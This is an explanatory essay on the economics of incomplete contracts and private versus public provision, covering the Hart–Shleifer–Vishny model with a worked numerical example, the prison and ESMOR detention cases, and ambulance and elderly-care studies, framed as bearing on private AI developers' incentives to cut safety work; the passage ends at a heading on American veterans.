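# Safety that contracts cannot specify, and the incentive of private AI developers to cut it

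## Incomplete contracts, ownership and quality that cannot be enforced

An incomplete contract does not settle what the parties must do in every circumstance that may arise. Almost all real contracts are incomplete. The economics of incomplete contracts studies who decides about the things a contract leaves out, and how those decisions affect everyone else. The theory began with commercial questions, such as why one firm buys another instead of signing a supply agreement with it. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, applied it to public services. They asked when a government should run a prison or a hospital with its own employees and when it should pay a private company to do so, given that the company can often save money by lowering quality in ways its contract does not forbid. Companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models raise a similar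 question, since much of the work that makes a model reliable and secure is hard to write as a term that a court or regulator could enforce.

### Who decides what the contract leaves out

Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), explains the basic idea with a power plant next to a coal mine. The plant signs a long contract for coal at a certain price and quality. It wants pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities, and nobody can say in advance which will matter. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the problem. High-ash coal is more expensive for the plant to burn and cheaper for the mine to produce, and the contract may well permit the mine to deliver it. The plant can offer to pay for cleaner coal, but the mine can hold out for a high price because bringing in coal from elsewhere is expensive.

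Suppose the plant's owner had bought the mine at the start. The owner could then order the mine's manager to dig low-ash coal, and replace her if she refused. The original agreement would have the same gap, but the plant's owner would now have the right to fill it. Sanford Grossman and Hart, and later Hart and John Moore, called this a residual control right and defined the owner of an asset as whoever may decide how to use it where no contract specifies the use. By this definition, a company that operates a government-built prison for five years is its owner for those five years.

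Buying the mine has a drawback too, because its manager then has less reason to look for better ways to run it. A manager who owns the mine can carry out her own idea and keep the gain. As an employee, she needs her boss's permission, and the boss can take a share of the gain in return.

None of this would matter if contracts covered everything. Shleifer argues in *State versus Private Ownership* that a government can contractually require a private postal carrier to serve thinly populated areas, since it already tells its own postal service where to deliver. This answers the common argument that only a public service will deliver there. The reasoning about incomplete contracts also applies to companies from which the government buys nothing. Hart and colleagues note that any regulatory policy can be read as an incomplete contract, with the same gaps and the same question of who fills them.

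### Observable, verifiable and non-contractible

Contracts have gaps partly because nobody can foresee every contingency, and partly because the parties may be unable to prove what they can both see. Economists call a fact observable if the parties can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to a court or another outside enforcer. Hart and Moore (2008), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, give the example of a wedding caterer. A judge can determine whether the caterer provided food, but not whether the cake was good, even though the family that ate it knows.

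Non-contractible quality is quality that matters to the buyer or the public but nobody can enforce, because nobody can specify it in advance or verify it afterwards. Shleifer's examples include how well a prison treats its inmates, how innovative a car maker is and how clean a utility keeps its water. The water example is debatable, because what counts as non-contractible depends on what people know how to measure, and once a laboratory can measure a contaminant cheaply, a contract can set a limit for it.

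Quality can be observable and still non-contractible, though people often confuse non-contractible quality with hidden quality. In the 1997 model, the government sees the decline in quality as clearly as the contractor does but cannot prove it to an outsider. Hidden quality is a further problem and can be a worse one. Hart and colleagues point out that patients often cannot tell that a hospital has withheld care to save money, so they do not go elsewhere.

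Non-contractible quality also differs from an externality, which is harm to people outside the bargain, such as the neighbours of a smoky factory. That harm may be fully verifiable, since an inspector can measure the smoke and the state can tax it. Poor non-contractible quality may hurt only the buyer, as when the power plant has to burn ashy coal. In a prison the two problems coincide, because the government signs the contract but the inmates, who are not party to it, have to live with the guards.

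If a provider breaks a written term and the buyer can prove it, the buyer can sue or withhold payment, but cutting non-contractible quality breaks no term. Hart and colleagues explicitly assume this in their model, where the contract is vague enough that the contractor can bring in a cheaper, worse method without violating it.

Quality shading means lowering non-contractible quality to save cost while keeping to the letter of the contract or rule. Hart and Moore use "shading" to mean retaliation by a party who feels shortchanged and so gives only what the letter of the contract demands, withholding what its spirit would call for. For example, an aggrieved caterer stints on the ingredients of a cake. Hart and Moore assume for simplicity that she is indifferent between doing the job well and doing it minimally, so saving money is not her motive. A prison company that shades quality in the sense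 used here does so to save money and need not feel aggrieved.

Hart himself points out a weakness in the theory's foundations. If both parties can see a fact, a well-designed contract might induce them to reveal it, and Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed how this could work. In the coal example, the mine's manager announces her production cost, and the plant either accepts her figure or challenges it with a lower one. If the plant challenges, she pays a large fine to a third party and then chooses whether to supply coal at a price halfway between the two figures. If she supplies it, she reveals that she overstated her cost, and the plant collects the fine. If she declines, the challenge fails and the plant pays a fine of its own. Because she anticipates these outcomes, she tells the truth at the outset, and the contract can depend on a fact that no court could have checked.

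Eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole published the scheme, Hart replied that he knew of no contract that works this way. He concluded that people are not fully rational, and conceded that economists still had no tractable, widely agreed theory of why contracts are incomplete. This is awkward for the formal theory but much less damaging to the practical argument, which requires only that contracts have gaps.

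### What a prison contract leaves open

Prisons were the main test case in 1997. Private companies then held about 3 percent of American prisoners, at a cost of perhaps 10 percent less per prisoner than public prisons. Hart and colleagues attribute most of the difference to wages. Public guards earned roughly 15 percent more than private ones, and labour made up two-thirds of prison costs, which accounts for the 10 percent almost exactly. Critics disputed the comparison, partly because private prisons seem to have received somewhat less violent prisoners.

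The best contracts of the time drew on the standards of the American Correctional Association, a body that accredits prisons. It had 463 standards for adult institutions, 38 of them mandatory, and a prison had to meet all of the mandatory ones and 90 percent of the rest. Some were hard to get around, such as the food standards, which covered the number of meals, the time between them and the calories in them. But most dealt with procedure. They required a prison to have a written policy on a given subject and staff to attend to it, but usually left the content of the policy to the prison. Inmates can complain or sue when guards break the written rules, but a prison with excellent written rules can still be violent.

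Hart and colleagues found the largest gaps in two areas, the use of force and the quality of staff. The mandatory standard restricted force to justifiable self-defence, the protection of people and property and the prevention of escapes, "and then only as a last resort". Applying this standard means judging whether force was justified in a scuffle that perhaps only the guards and inmates saw. A 1990 contract between Nashville's government and the Corrections Corporation of America (CCA), a private prison company, was looser and allowed non-deadly force to enforce the institution's rules and orders. On staff, the standards required 120 hours of training in an officer's first year and 40 hours a year after that, but barely addressed how good the training or the officers should be. The Nashville contract added that a quarter of the security staff should have a year's experience when the prison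 opened. A guard's judgement in a fight is harder to measure than hours of training or years of experience, so a company could satisfy every one of these clauses with the cheapest guards it could find.

It is harder to establish whether companies did so and whether inmates suffered for it. In 1995 the state of Tennessee compared one CCA prison with two public ones. Over fifteen months the private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, against 21 and 51 in the public prisons, and 30 uses of force, against 4 and 6. The state's evaluators nonetheless judged all three prisons to be of very high quality. They played down the injury figures because the prisons may have had different reporting practices. A prison that records every minor injury will look more violent than one that records only serious ones, and three prisons are too few to tell careful reporting from real danger. Hart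 and colleagues call the numbers suggestive, but also cite a survey of three women's prisons in New Mexico that favoured the private one. Firmer tests come from services with larger samples, such as ambulances and hospitals.

### The ESMOR detention centre

ESMOR, a private company, ran a 300-bed detention centre in Elizabeth, New Jersey, for the Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS). The centre held people stopped at Kennedy and Newark airports, many of them asylum seekers. On June 18, 1995, ten months after it opened, detainees attacked two guards, the duty supervisor ordered the staff out of the building, and police retook it about five hours later. INS investigators had visited earlier that month after complaints of abuse. Their findings, in the agency's *The Elizabeth, New Jersey Contract Detention Facility Operated by ESMOR Inc* (1995), make it possible to distinguish what the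 contract allowed from what breached it.

The contract described the services that ESMOR had to deliver and let the company decide how to deliver them. It based the guards' minimum pay on the grade "Security Guard II", which the investigators thought suited guarding a warehouse better than guarding people. ESMOR built its bid on those wages, which helped it win. The company had to supply the equivalent of 127 full-time staff, as it had proposed, but could choose how many people to employ. The pay attracted too few qualified applicants, staff turnover was about 60 percent, and ESMOR filled the posts with overtime. The contract set no limit on the length of a shift, and on the night of the riot nine of the thirteen guards on duty were working a second consecutive eight-hour shift. The contract also did not require the agency to approve the company's policies, including its emergency plan. The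 agency paid for medical care outside the centre, and a visiting physician judged that ESMOR's own clinic should have handled 70 percent of the outside referrals.

Other failings plainly breached the contract. It required 40 hours of training before a guard took up a post and 160 hours within the first year. Fourteen guards who received their first 40 hours in March 1995 had all been working for at least two months. ESMOR also used guards without security clearance, left posts empty and changed its policies without notifying the agency. Anyone with the rosters and personnel files could have proved most of this. The remedy was enforcement, which the agency did poorly. Its own investigators rated the local office's oversight "minimally effective".

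The 1997 model fits part of the story badly because it assumes that the buyer can see quality fall. At Elizabeth, the agency's officer on site said the centre's manager had told him that company policy was to keep the agency in the dark as much as possible.

Several of the gaps were also avoidable. The agency's regional offices had recommended changes to its standard description of the work, but headquarters was reluctant to alter a text it meant to use at every detention site. After the riot, Immigration and Naturalization Service investigators proposed limits on double shifts, a higher grade for guards and formal approval of policies. A court can verify a shift limit as easily as the number of meals, so its absence was a drafting failure, not a limit on what contracts can do. Redrafting would have done less about the conduct of guards on the midnight shift, when most of the alleged physical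 abuse took place. Even there, the law provided a remedy, though slowly. In November 2007, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Esmor Correctional Services lawsuit (re immigration detention facility)*, a jury found the company negligent in hiring, training and supervising its guards and awarded $100,000 to the plaintiffs who had not settled.

ESMOR is weaker evidence about private ownership than it first appears. The riot began as cover for an escape plan, and detainees also blamed slow hearings, for which the government was largely responsible. The Village Voice's *The Worst Prison System in America*, which drew on interviews with more than fifty immigration detainees around the country, found similar practices in centres that the government ran itself. After the centre reopened in 1997 under a different company, CCA, Prison Legal News' *Abuses Continue at Private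 INS Facility* reported continuing problems there.

Better drafting and stricter enforcement would have fixed much of what went wrong at Elizabeth, whoever ran it. Ownership matters for the decisions about staff and the use of force that no contract can specify. A private operator may hire the cheapest guards its contract permits, and a government that wants better ones has to bargain and pay for them. A government that runs the prison itself can forbid the warden to hire the cheapest guards. But a public warden who needs permission for every change and keeps little of the gain has less reason to develop a better rehabilitation programme or a cheaper way of running the kitchen.

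## Why a private owner cuts costs too far

In their 1997 model, Hart and colleagues represent the contrast between a private operator and a public warden with two people, M, who manages the facility, and G, an official who acts for the rest of society. They use the model to examine how much cost-cutting would be right, given that some loss of quality may be worth the money saved. Arguments about privatisation often skip this question.

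### Two dates and two kinds of effort

At date 0, G and M sign a long-term contract for a basic service at a price P₀. P₀ is M's fee as a contractor if he owns the facility, and his wage if G owns it. The basic service is worth B₀ to society, and M spends C₀ to provide it.

M then chooses how much effort to put into cutting costs and how much into quality innovation. Cost-cutting effort e, such as working out how to run the prison with fewer guards, saves M c(e) but lowers quality by an amount worth b(e) to society. Innovation effort i, such as developing a better security routine, yields β(i), the value of the improvement minus the cost of providing it. Each unit of effort costs M one unit of money. The service is therefore worth B₀ − b(e) + β(i), and M's total cost is C₀ − c(e) + e + i. Savings and improvements have diminishing returns, so the first units of effort achieve a lot and later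 units less.

At date 1, G and M both know what M has come up with, and they can renegotiate. Effort, savings, damage and M's costs are all observable but not verifiable, so a contract cannot simply oblige M to share his savings. By now they also depend on each other, because society has no other prison to use and M has no other customer.

The bargaining follows two rules: any change in how M uses the facility needs the owner's approval, and G and M split the gain from reaching an agreement 50:50, which economists call Nash bargaining between equals. Calculating that gain requires knowing what each of them would get if the talks failed.

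### What each side gets if the talks fail

Suppose M owns the facility. He can bring in the cheaper staffing without asking anyone, and he does, because the saving is his. He will not bring in the quality improvement, because G has no obligation to pay for something outside the contract. If the talks fail, then, G gets B₀ − P₀ − b(e) and M gets P₀ − C₀ + c(e) − e − i. All they have left to bargain over is the improvement, worth β(i), and each takes half. M ends up with

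P₀ − C₀ + c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i.

The damage b(e) does not appear in this expression, so M works on cost-cutting until one more unit of effort saves exactly one unit of money. That condition is c′ = 1, where the prime means the gain from one more unit of effort. His condition for quality effort is β′/2 = 1, since he puts in all of the effort and keeps half of the result.

G would never offer M enough to keep the better guards, because once M has found a cut, the two of them are jointly better off using it. This follows from Hart and colleagues' assumption that the damage from a cut never exceeds the money it saves. The loss arises earlier, when M spends more effort on finding cuts than their net benefit justifies.

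Now suppose that G owns the facility and M is an employee. M needs permission for both kinds of change. If the talks fail, G can hire another manager, who can carry out part of M's ideas because other people in the organisation have learned about them. The replaceability λ is the share of an innovation's value that needs the manager who devised it. Without M, G can still realise the remaining share, 1 − λ, so G gets B₀ − P₀ + (1 − λ)[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] and M gets P₀ − C₀ − e − i. What they bargain over is the part that needs M, and after the split he has

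P₀ − C₀ + (λ/2)[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i.

This time M takes account of the damage, because G will reward him only for the gain left after subtracting it. But his share of the net gain from anything he does is at most half, which he gets if he is irreplaceable (λ = 1). If λ = 0.5, he gets a quarter.

A public-spirited official (G) can still take the gains from a warden's (M's) hard work, because Hart and colleagues define G's interest as the welfare of everyone except M, who has only a negligible share of the vote. If G gave M's welfare the same weight as everyone else's, the two could reach the first-best, meaning the effort levels they would choose if they could write everything into an enforceable contract. These levels maximise the whole surplus, c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i, no matter who receives it.

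| | Cost-cutting effort | Quality effort |
|---|---|---|
| First-best | c′ − b′ = 1 | β′ = 1 |
| Private owner | c′ = 1 | β′/2 = 1 |
| Public manager | (λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1 | λβ′/2 = 1 |

### The five propositions

Propositions 1 and 2 follow from these conditions. A private owner puts too much effort into cutting costs and too little into improving quality. A public manager puts too little into both. He puts less effort into quality than a private owner would, or the same amount if he is irreplaceable. Neither form of ownership achieves the first-best outcome, so the choice depends on which errors do less harm.

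Under Proposition 3, private ownership is better in two cases. In the first, cutting costs barely affects quality, so it hardly matters that the owner ignores the damage. Hart and colleagues give rubbish collection as an example. In the second, there is little scope for cutting costs and public managers are easily replaced. A private owner then cuts only slightly too far, and still works harder on quality than a public manager would. Private ownership is also better for weapons, for a related reason. Cost-cutting could ruin a weapon, but a government can keep the damage, b(e), small by writing performance requirements into the contract, and innovation matters a great deal.

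By Proposition 4, public ownership is better when the damage from cost-cutting cancels nearly all of the saving and either the public manager is close to irreplaceable or there is little room for quality innovation. Heavy damage alone is not enough, because a public manager with no reason to improve anything may forgo improvements worth more than the damage a private manager would do. Hart and colleagues think that prisons come close to meeting these conditions.

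Proposition 5 compares observable costs and quality under private and public ownership. Costs are always lower under private ownership, but quality may be higher or lower, because a private owner does more to damage it and more to improve it. The model therefore needs two kinds of effort; if cost-cutting were the only kind, public provision would always cost more and be better. Hart and colleagues were blunter in the 1996 draft of the paper, writing that private firms deliver both lower costs and higher quality in just about any industry. They called government ownership generally "a mistake on both margins", though they meant prisons as an exception.

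In the model, the manager M owns the company he runs, but few large companies are owned by their managers. Hart and colleagues argue that a company owned by shareholders would still cut costs too far, because the shareholders and the manager can divide the savings and ignore the damage. They are less sure how shareholder ownership affects improvements in quality. A salaried manager has to share the gain from an improvement with the shareholders as well as the government, which weakens his incentive to make one, but dispersed shareholders may find it harder to replace him than a government would.

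### A worked example

The following example uses numbers that are not from the paper to show the size of the errors. Let the saving be c = 4√e and the gain from quality innovation be β = 4√i. Let the damage be a fixed fraction θ of the saving, so b = θc, and let λ = 0.5. All surpluses are measured above the value of the basic service.

If θ = 0.75, every unit saved destroys three-quarters of a unit of quality. The private owner sets c′ = 2/√e equal to 1, which gives e = 4. He saves 8 and does damage of 6, for a net benefit of 2. Since this took 4 units of effort, his cost-cutting loses society 2. His quality work takes 1 unit of effort and produces a gain of 4, for a net gain of 3, so the total surplus is 1.

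| θ = 0.75 | First-best | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-cutting effort e | 0.25 | 4 | 0.016 |
| Saving c | 2 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Damage b | 1.5 | 6 | 0.375 |
| Quality effort i | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Quality gain β | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Surplus | 4.25 | 1 | 1.86 |

The private owner puts sixteen times the ideal effort into cutting costs. The public manager puts in only about a sixteenth of the ideal effort, but this loses little surplus, because at θ = 0.75 even ideal cost-cutting adds only 0.25. Most of the first-best surplus comes from quality innovation, and the public manager falls far short of the ideal there too. Public ownership still produces more total surplus, 1.86 compared with 1, because it avoids the private owner's loss on cost-cutting.

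If θ is 0.25 instead, the private owner behaves exactly as before, because the damage doesn't affect his decision. He still saves 8, but the damage is now only 2 and the surplus is 5. The public manager responds to the lower damage by cutting costs a little more, which yields a surplus of 2.73. The first-best surplus is 6.25. The ranking flips near θ = 0.63, where private and public ownership yield the same surplus. If the public manager were irreplaceable, it would flip at one third, so a change in λ alone can reverse the ranking for services with θ between those two values.

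Private ownership can be the better choice even when it lowers quality. In this example, the private service has worse quality than the public one once θ passes about 0.30, but it has the larger surplus until θ reaches 0.63. Between those values, the savings are worth more than the quality lost. Someone who compared only quality would therefore choose public ownership too often, and someone who compared only cost would never choose it.

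Making the damage proportional to the saving simplifies the paper's assumptions. Hart and colleagues let damage rise at a constant or increasing rate as effort grows, while here its growth slows along with that of the saving. They also assume that the extra saving from more effort eventually shrinks to nothing and that the extra damage never exceeds it. Damage that rises at a constant or increasing rate must eventually break that limit, so their assumptions can hold together only over a limited range of effort. Proposition 4 itself uses damage almost equal to the saving, so the two curves have much the same shape. The exact crossing points depend on the chosen curves and are not estimates for any real service.

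### When the owner bears part of the damage

In the 1997 model, the private owner bears none of the damage he does. Real owners usually bear some of it. They may lose customers, pay damages to people they have hurt or fail to win the next contract. A simple extension, which is not in the paper, is to let the owner bear a share k of the damage, where k lies between 0 and 1. His condition for cost-cutting then becomes

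c′ − kb′ = 1.

When k = 0 this is the original model, and when k = 1 the owner cuts costs exactly as much as he should. Hart and colleagues consider one case that corresponds to full internalisation, in which informed customers choose among perfectly competitive suppliers and pay less for lower quality. The supplier then also receives the full value of his improvements, whereas raising k alone does not increase quality innovation.

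In the earlier example with θ = 0.75, public ownership led by 1.86 to 1. As k rises, the private owner's surplus climbs quickly, because the first cuts he gives up are the most wasteful. Public ownership loses its lead once k passes about 0.21. The private surplus is 2.69 at k = 0.5 and 3.25 at k = 1, which is 1 short of the first-best because he still receives only half the value of his improvements. A private owner who bears little more than a fifth of the harm he causes can therefore be the better choice, even though he still cuts costs much too far.

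That low threshold depends on a weak public alternative. With an irreplaceable public manager, public ownership yields 3.19 at the same θ, and k has to reach about 0.83 before private ownership matches it. So the strength of the outside checks on a company can decide which form of ownership does better, but how strong they must be depends on how well the public body would do the job. Similarly, when an AI developer saves money on safety testing, much depends on how much of the resulting harm the company would bear, and through which channel.

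A single number k is a crude summary, because the share of harm the owner bears varies with the kind of harm. Customers may punish a visible fault severely but not a hidden one, and a court may award damages for injuries but not for a higher risk that never led to harm. The owner will cut where k is lowest, so his average share may look reassuring while the cuts he makes are among the most harmful.

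### Politicians who are not benevolent

Hart and colleagues first assume that G is honest and wants what is best for the public. They then drop this assumption in two ways, which lead to opposite conclusions.

In the first case, a politician who takes bribes decides whether to privatise a prison, and an honest official handles the contract afterwards. If the politician sells the prison, its new owner can expect to bargain for half of the surplus from running it. Many identical companies compete to be that owner, so they bid the bribe up to the full value of that half. If the politician keeps the prison public, he can sell only the post of warden. Nobody will pay for that post, because the honest official can replace the warden before the contract is signed. The corrupt politician therefore always privatises, whether or not it is efficient. Lazy politicians also strengthen the case against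 privatisation, because a long contract locks the government into any bad terms they agreed to.

Patronage, by contrast, leads to too little privatisation, because a politician who wants the votes of public employees can more easily give them jobs and high wages if the government runs the service. The extra staff may even make the service too good. Hart and colleagues suggest that state airlines such as Air France and Lufthansa offered more quality than was worth paying for. If so, lower quality at a private airline would not show that it was less efficient. Anyone using the model has to judge from other evidence which vice is more common in the government concerned.

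A different complaint is that governments in practice write and enforce contracts poorly, even when the relevant facts are measurable. Dagdeviren and Robertson's *A critical assessment of the incomplete contracts theory for private participation* examines Ghana's urban water supply, which a Dutch and South African consortium managed from 2006 under a five-year contract. The contract required the operator to cut non-revenue water, meaning water that earns the utility nothing, by at least five per cent a year, but did not set a baseline. The parties were supposed to agree on one within months, but in 2010, a year before the contract expired, they were still negotiating over baselines, penalties and incentives. The operator also breached the contract's standards for bacteria and chemicals in the water.

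Dagdeviren and Robertson conclude that the theory gives no guidance on efficient ownership and that private firms can hold up the state as easily as the state can hold up private firms. The Ghana case supports the claim about hold-up better than the claim about ownership. Ghana's problems, like many of those at Elizabeth, largely involved terms that a capable buyer could have written and enforced. Still, anyone who takes the model's contract for granted will overestimate what privatisation delivers in a country where the state cannot enforce even the measurable terms.

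*Is public ownership or privatisation better* (2025), a working paper from the World Inequality Lab, goes further and rejects the idea that private contractors invariably cut costs and innovate more than public employees if the government can set the terms by regulation. It calls the claims of Hart and others "evidence-free assertions". Their model predicts that private costs are always lower and that private effort on quality is at least as high, so evidence of the opposite would count against it. But regulation on its own does not refute the argument, because gaps in regulation limit how far it can reduce b(e).

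### Owners with limited wealth

Hart and colleagues assume that M can afford to pay in advance for everything that ownership will later bring him. If he can't, the price at date 0 cannot make up for how the surplus is later divided, and the choice of owner no longer depends only on the size of the surplus. In their foreign policy example, a government has privatised its State Department and written a policy towards each country into the contract. When Russia renounced communism, the government would have had to pay the contractor to change course. It would have had to pay again after every other surprise, and the payments could be enormous.

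In principle, the government could recover the money by auctioning the contract at the start for a vast sum. But bidders are unlikely to have that much, and a bank would hesitate to lend it, because the contractor could refuse to extract the money for the loan from the government unless the bank reduced his debt. Hart and colleagues conclude that a government should conduct foreign policy through its own employees.

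They make a similar argument about armed forces, where a private owner could threaten to withhold weapons in an emergency. A public general might try the same thing, but the government can dismiss him as soon as it suspects him. With a private army, it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, which might come too late. This advantage of public control comes from being able to act on a suspicion that would not stand up in court, and it does not depend on the effort conditions in the model.

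### Quality that both sides can see

G and M both see how much quality a cost cut destroys, so they always adopt a change that benefits them jointly and drop any that does not. Schmitz (2023), in *The Proper Scope of Government Reconsidered*, counts this as a major shortcoming of the whole literature that followed the 1997 paper, because wasteful decisions at delivery are common in practice but the theory can explain only wasteful effort beforehand. In the standard theory, ownership also stops mattering once the parties can write incentive contracts. Schmitz traces both problems to the assumption that the two sides have the same information, and shows that when their information differs, ownership matters even if incentive contracts are feasible.

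Hidden damage also weakens the government's veto, because an official who cannot see what a cut will do may well approve it. The worked example suggests that public ownership would still keep some of its advantage. If, at θ = 0.75, G overlooked the damage and rewarded M as if every cut were harmless, M would save 2 and do damage of 1.5. That is four times the damage he did under a watchful G but only a quarter of what the private owner does, because M keeps just a quarter of each saving and so has little incentive to find cuts. The total surplus would rise slightly, to 2, since he had been cutting costs too little.

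A more fundamental criticism concerns the assumption that M and G cannot describe future changes in advance but can forecast what those changes will be worth. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that people who can put probabilities on their future payoffs need not lose anything by being unable to describe the events behind them. They say the conditions for this hold in most of the incomplete-contract models they know. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, adds that although the parties do no worse than if they could describe the events, they may still do worse than under a contract that covers every event, because contracts can be incomplete for other reasons. *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) answers the criticism with a model meant to give incomplete contracts a rigorous basis. The 1997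 results are therefore better defended by appeal to what courts cannot verify than to what nobody could have described.

### Damage greater than the saving

Hart and colleagues assume throughout that a cut saves at least as much as it destroys. They admit that this is a substantive assumption, and mention untrained prison guards as a case where it might fail. Skipping an inspection is another, since it saves a few hours' wages and can lead to a disaster.

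If the damage exceeds the saving, society is best off with no such cost-cutting. Hart (2003), in *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership*, gives a closely related example in which a builder can fit a prison with an electric fence. The fence lets the operator employ fewer guards but reduces quality in ways the government did not intend. Hart assumes that even the first unit of effort on such schemes costs society more than it yields, so the marginal saving c′ minus the marginal harm b′ is always below 1, the cost of a unit of effort. The ideal effort is therefore zero, but a company that both builds and runs the prison continues until c′ = 1, as it would if the scheme did no harm.

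A company that only builds the prison, for a fixed price, puts no effort into the scheme, because the saving would go to whoever runs it. Both companies are private, so the temptation comes from keeping the saving, and a government can remove it by giving out separate contracts for building and running the prison. The drawback is that the builder then has no reason to make the prison pleasant or easy to run, and will build the cheapest one the contract permits.

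Suppose θ is 1.25 in the worked example. The private owner still saves 8, but he now does damage of 10 and spends 4 on the cost-cutting effort. Even counting the gain from his quality innovation, society is 3 worse off than with the basic service. A public manager whose employer can see the damage does not cut costs, because doing so would create no net gain for the two to share, and the surplus is 1.75.

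Under the bargaining rule of the 1997 model, G would now have a reason to pay the private owner to shelve the harmful cut. This would prevent the damage but worsen the incentive, because the owner could earn money by inventing harmful cuts and agreeing not to use them. His effort would rise from 4 to about 5. Where the harm falls on a scattered public that has nobody to bargain for it, nobody pays the owner to shelve the cut, and the damage occurs.

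If nobody pays the owner to hold back, private ownership does as well as public ownership at θ = 1.25 only when the owner's share of the damage, k, reaches about 0.51, compared with 0.21 at θ = 0.75. He gives up harmful cuts entirely only when his share of the damage is at least as large as the saving, which here means a k of 0.8. A smaller share is enough when the harm is much worse. If a cut destroys ten times what it saves, bearing a tenth of the damage is enough to deter him. But he has to be able to pay that tenth, and the harm from a single disaster can be many times what the company is worth.

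## Tests of the model in ambulances, elderly care and hospitals

The prediction that private owners save money by cutting quality that contracts cannot enforce is hard to test, because a researcher has to measure something the contract leaves out. Researchers usually compare death rates, which few contracts mention. With enough patients, they can find differences that no official could prove about a single provider. But people also rarely end up with a public or private provider by chance, so a gap in death rates may only reflect differences between the patients each provider receives.

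### Stockholm's ambulances

Ambulances in Stockholm County largely avoid both problems. In *The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms*, Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022) studied the years 2009 to 2016, when a public company and two or three private ones worked side by side. The private companies bid for five-year contracts with an almost entirely fixed annual payment, so they could keep whatever they saved on running the service.

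Under these contracts the county could fine a company if a crew took more than 90 seconds to get ready for an emergency, or 180 seconds for a less urgent call. It could also fine a company for leaving an ambulance out of service or sending one without a specialist nurse. The county monitored how long crews took to reach patients but did not fine companies for slow arrivals, and no penalty depended on whether the patient survived.

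Patients and ambulance crews cannot choose each other. Dispatchers normally send the nearest ambulance, whoever owns it. But the private companies mostly covered the suburbs and outlying towns, where callers were younger and healthier, so a raw comparison makes private ambulances look safer. Knutsson and Tyrefors therefore divided the county into cells of about 190 by 140 metres and compared callers within the same cell. For example, one caller might get a public crew and a neighbour a private one because the public ambulance is already out. About 16,000 cells had both kinds of crew, and the data cover nearly 1.1 million call-outs. As a check, Knutsson and Tyrefors compared 36 characteristics that a crew could not have influenced, such as age and earlier diagnoses. Within cells, only two differed significantly between patients with public and private crews, about as many as chance would produce.

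Private crews responded to a dispatch 8 seconds sooner, an improvement of almost 8 percent, and reached the patient 61 seconds sooner. But their patients' death rate was 0.1 percentage points higher after one day and 0.42 points higher after three years, on a base of 31 percent. Knutsson and Tyrefors calculate that this means about 420 additional deaths for each year of private service, assuming private crews see 100,000 patients a year. Their sample has closer to 80,000, which would mean about 340 deaths. Both figures are net of any lives the faster arrivals saved.

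The extra deaths were mainly among patients whom the crew did not take to hospital. Public crews left about 10 percent of patients at home, and private crews left 3.2 percentage points more. Private crews were also 35 percent more likely to record a vague diagnosis, such as "general other", and they recorded fewer heart and circulatory conditions. Private and public crews did not differ in how often they recorded cardiac arrest, which is hard to miss. Knutsson and Tyrefors estimate from hospital records that about a third of the additional patients left at home were ill enough that a hospital would have admitted them.

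The payment was fixed, so the companies earned nothing extra by leaving people at home. Knutsson and Tyrefors trace the difference to staffing. The public company lost 12.8 percent of its employees a year, and the rate at the private companies was 8.5 percentage points higher. Private employees earned about 10 percent more a year but worked at least 17 percent more hours, so their hourly pay was about 6 percent lower. Swedish law caps overtime at 200 hours a year, and one company avoided the cap by employing its crews through a subsidiary staffing agency. A company could satisfy the clause on specialist nurses by hiring the cheapest people with the right certificate, much as a prison company could satisfy a clause on hours of training. Some of these staffing differences are statistically uncertain, and part of the evidence comes from newspapers and unions, so the explanation is less certain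 than the finding on deaths.

Another possible explanation is that good nurses prefer a public employer and are in limited supply. If so, the county would gain little by taking over the whole service, because it would have to hire the weaker nurses too. Knutsson and Tyrefors reply that nurses move between the two sectors at similar rates in both directions, and that about ten times as many specialist nurses live in the county as work in its ambulances. Private employees also leave ambulance work altogether more often than public ones, which suggests that poor conditions reduce the supply of ambulance nurses. Knutsson and Tyrefors accept that these tests are only suggestive.

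The county paid €93.9 for an hour of private service, about 20 percent less than the €116.7 it paid for an hour of public service. Paying the public rate for every private hour would have cost another €6.2 million a year. Knutsson and Tyrefors value the lost years of life at €10 million annually, or 1.6 times the saving, even when they count each year as worth only a tenth of a year in full health. Hart and colleagues assumed that such damage never exceeds the saving. The €6.2 million leaves out any savings the companies kept as profit, but these would have had to reach nearly €4 million a year, out of revenue of €25.7 million, to close the gap.

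A million call-outs make the estimate precise, but they all come from one public company and two or three private ones. The study shows convincingly that these private companies did worse on mortality than this public one. It is weaker evidence about private ambulance companies in general, since one unusually good public company could produce the same result.

### Elderly care in Sweden

About a third of Swedish municipalities, which are responsible for nursing homes, brought in private operators between 1990 and 2009. Bergman, Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *Privatization and Quality*, found that this reduced deaths among old people. They compared the change in death rates among people aged 70 and over in municipalities that outsourced with the change in those that did not. To remove local trends in health, they then subtracted the change among each municipality's residents aged 60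 to 69, who are much less likely to live in a nursing home.

Mortality fell by 1.7 percent, which corresponds to about four extra weeks for a new resident with two years to live. The cost per resident also fell by 1.7 percent. Total spending did not fall, apparently because municipalities added places.

No contract rewarded operators for keeping residents alive. Bergman, Lundberg and Spagnolo (2012) give two likely reasons in an earlier version of the research. A single home has too few residents to distinguish good care from luck, and an operator whose pay depended on survival would want to avoid the frailest people.

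Bergman and colleagues say that they estimate the combined effect of private provision and competition, so these results do not isolate the effect of a change of owner. In municipalities that outsourced, private companies ran on average only 28.6 percent of the beds in 2008, but the death rates cover everyone in the municipality. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from public homes that had to compete for the first time.

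Mortality is also only one part of quality. The 2012 version used a survey of residents and their relatives, and found no significant difference in satisfaction between municipalities that outsourced and those that did not. Among the municipalities that outsourced, satisfaction was lower where companies ran a larger share of the homes. This was a single survey, so other differences between the municipalities could explain the pattern. But residents may have lived slightly longer in homes that they or their families liked less.

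### American veterans

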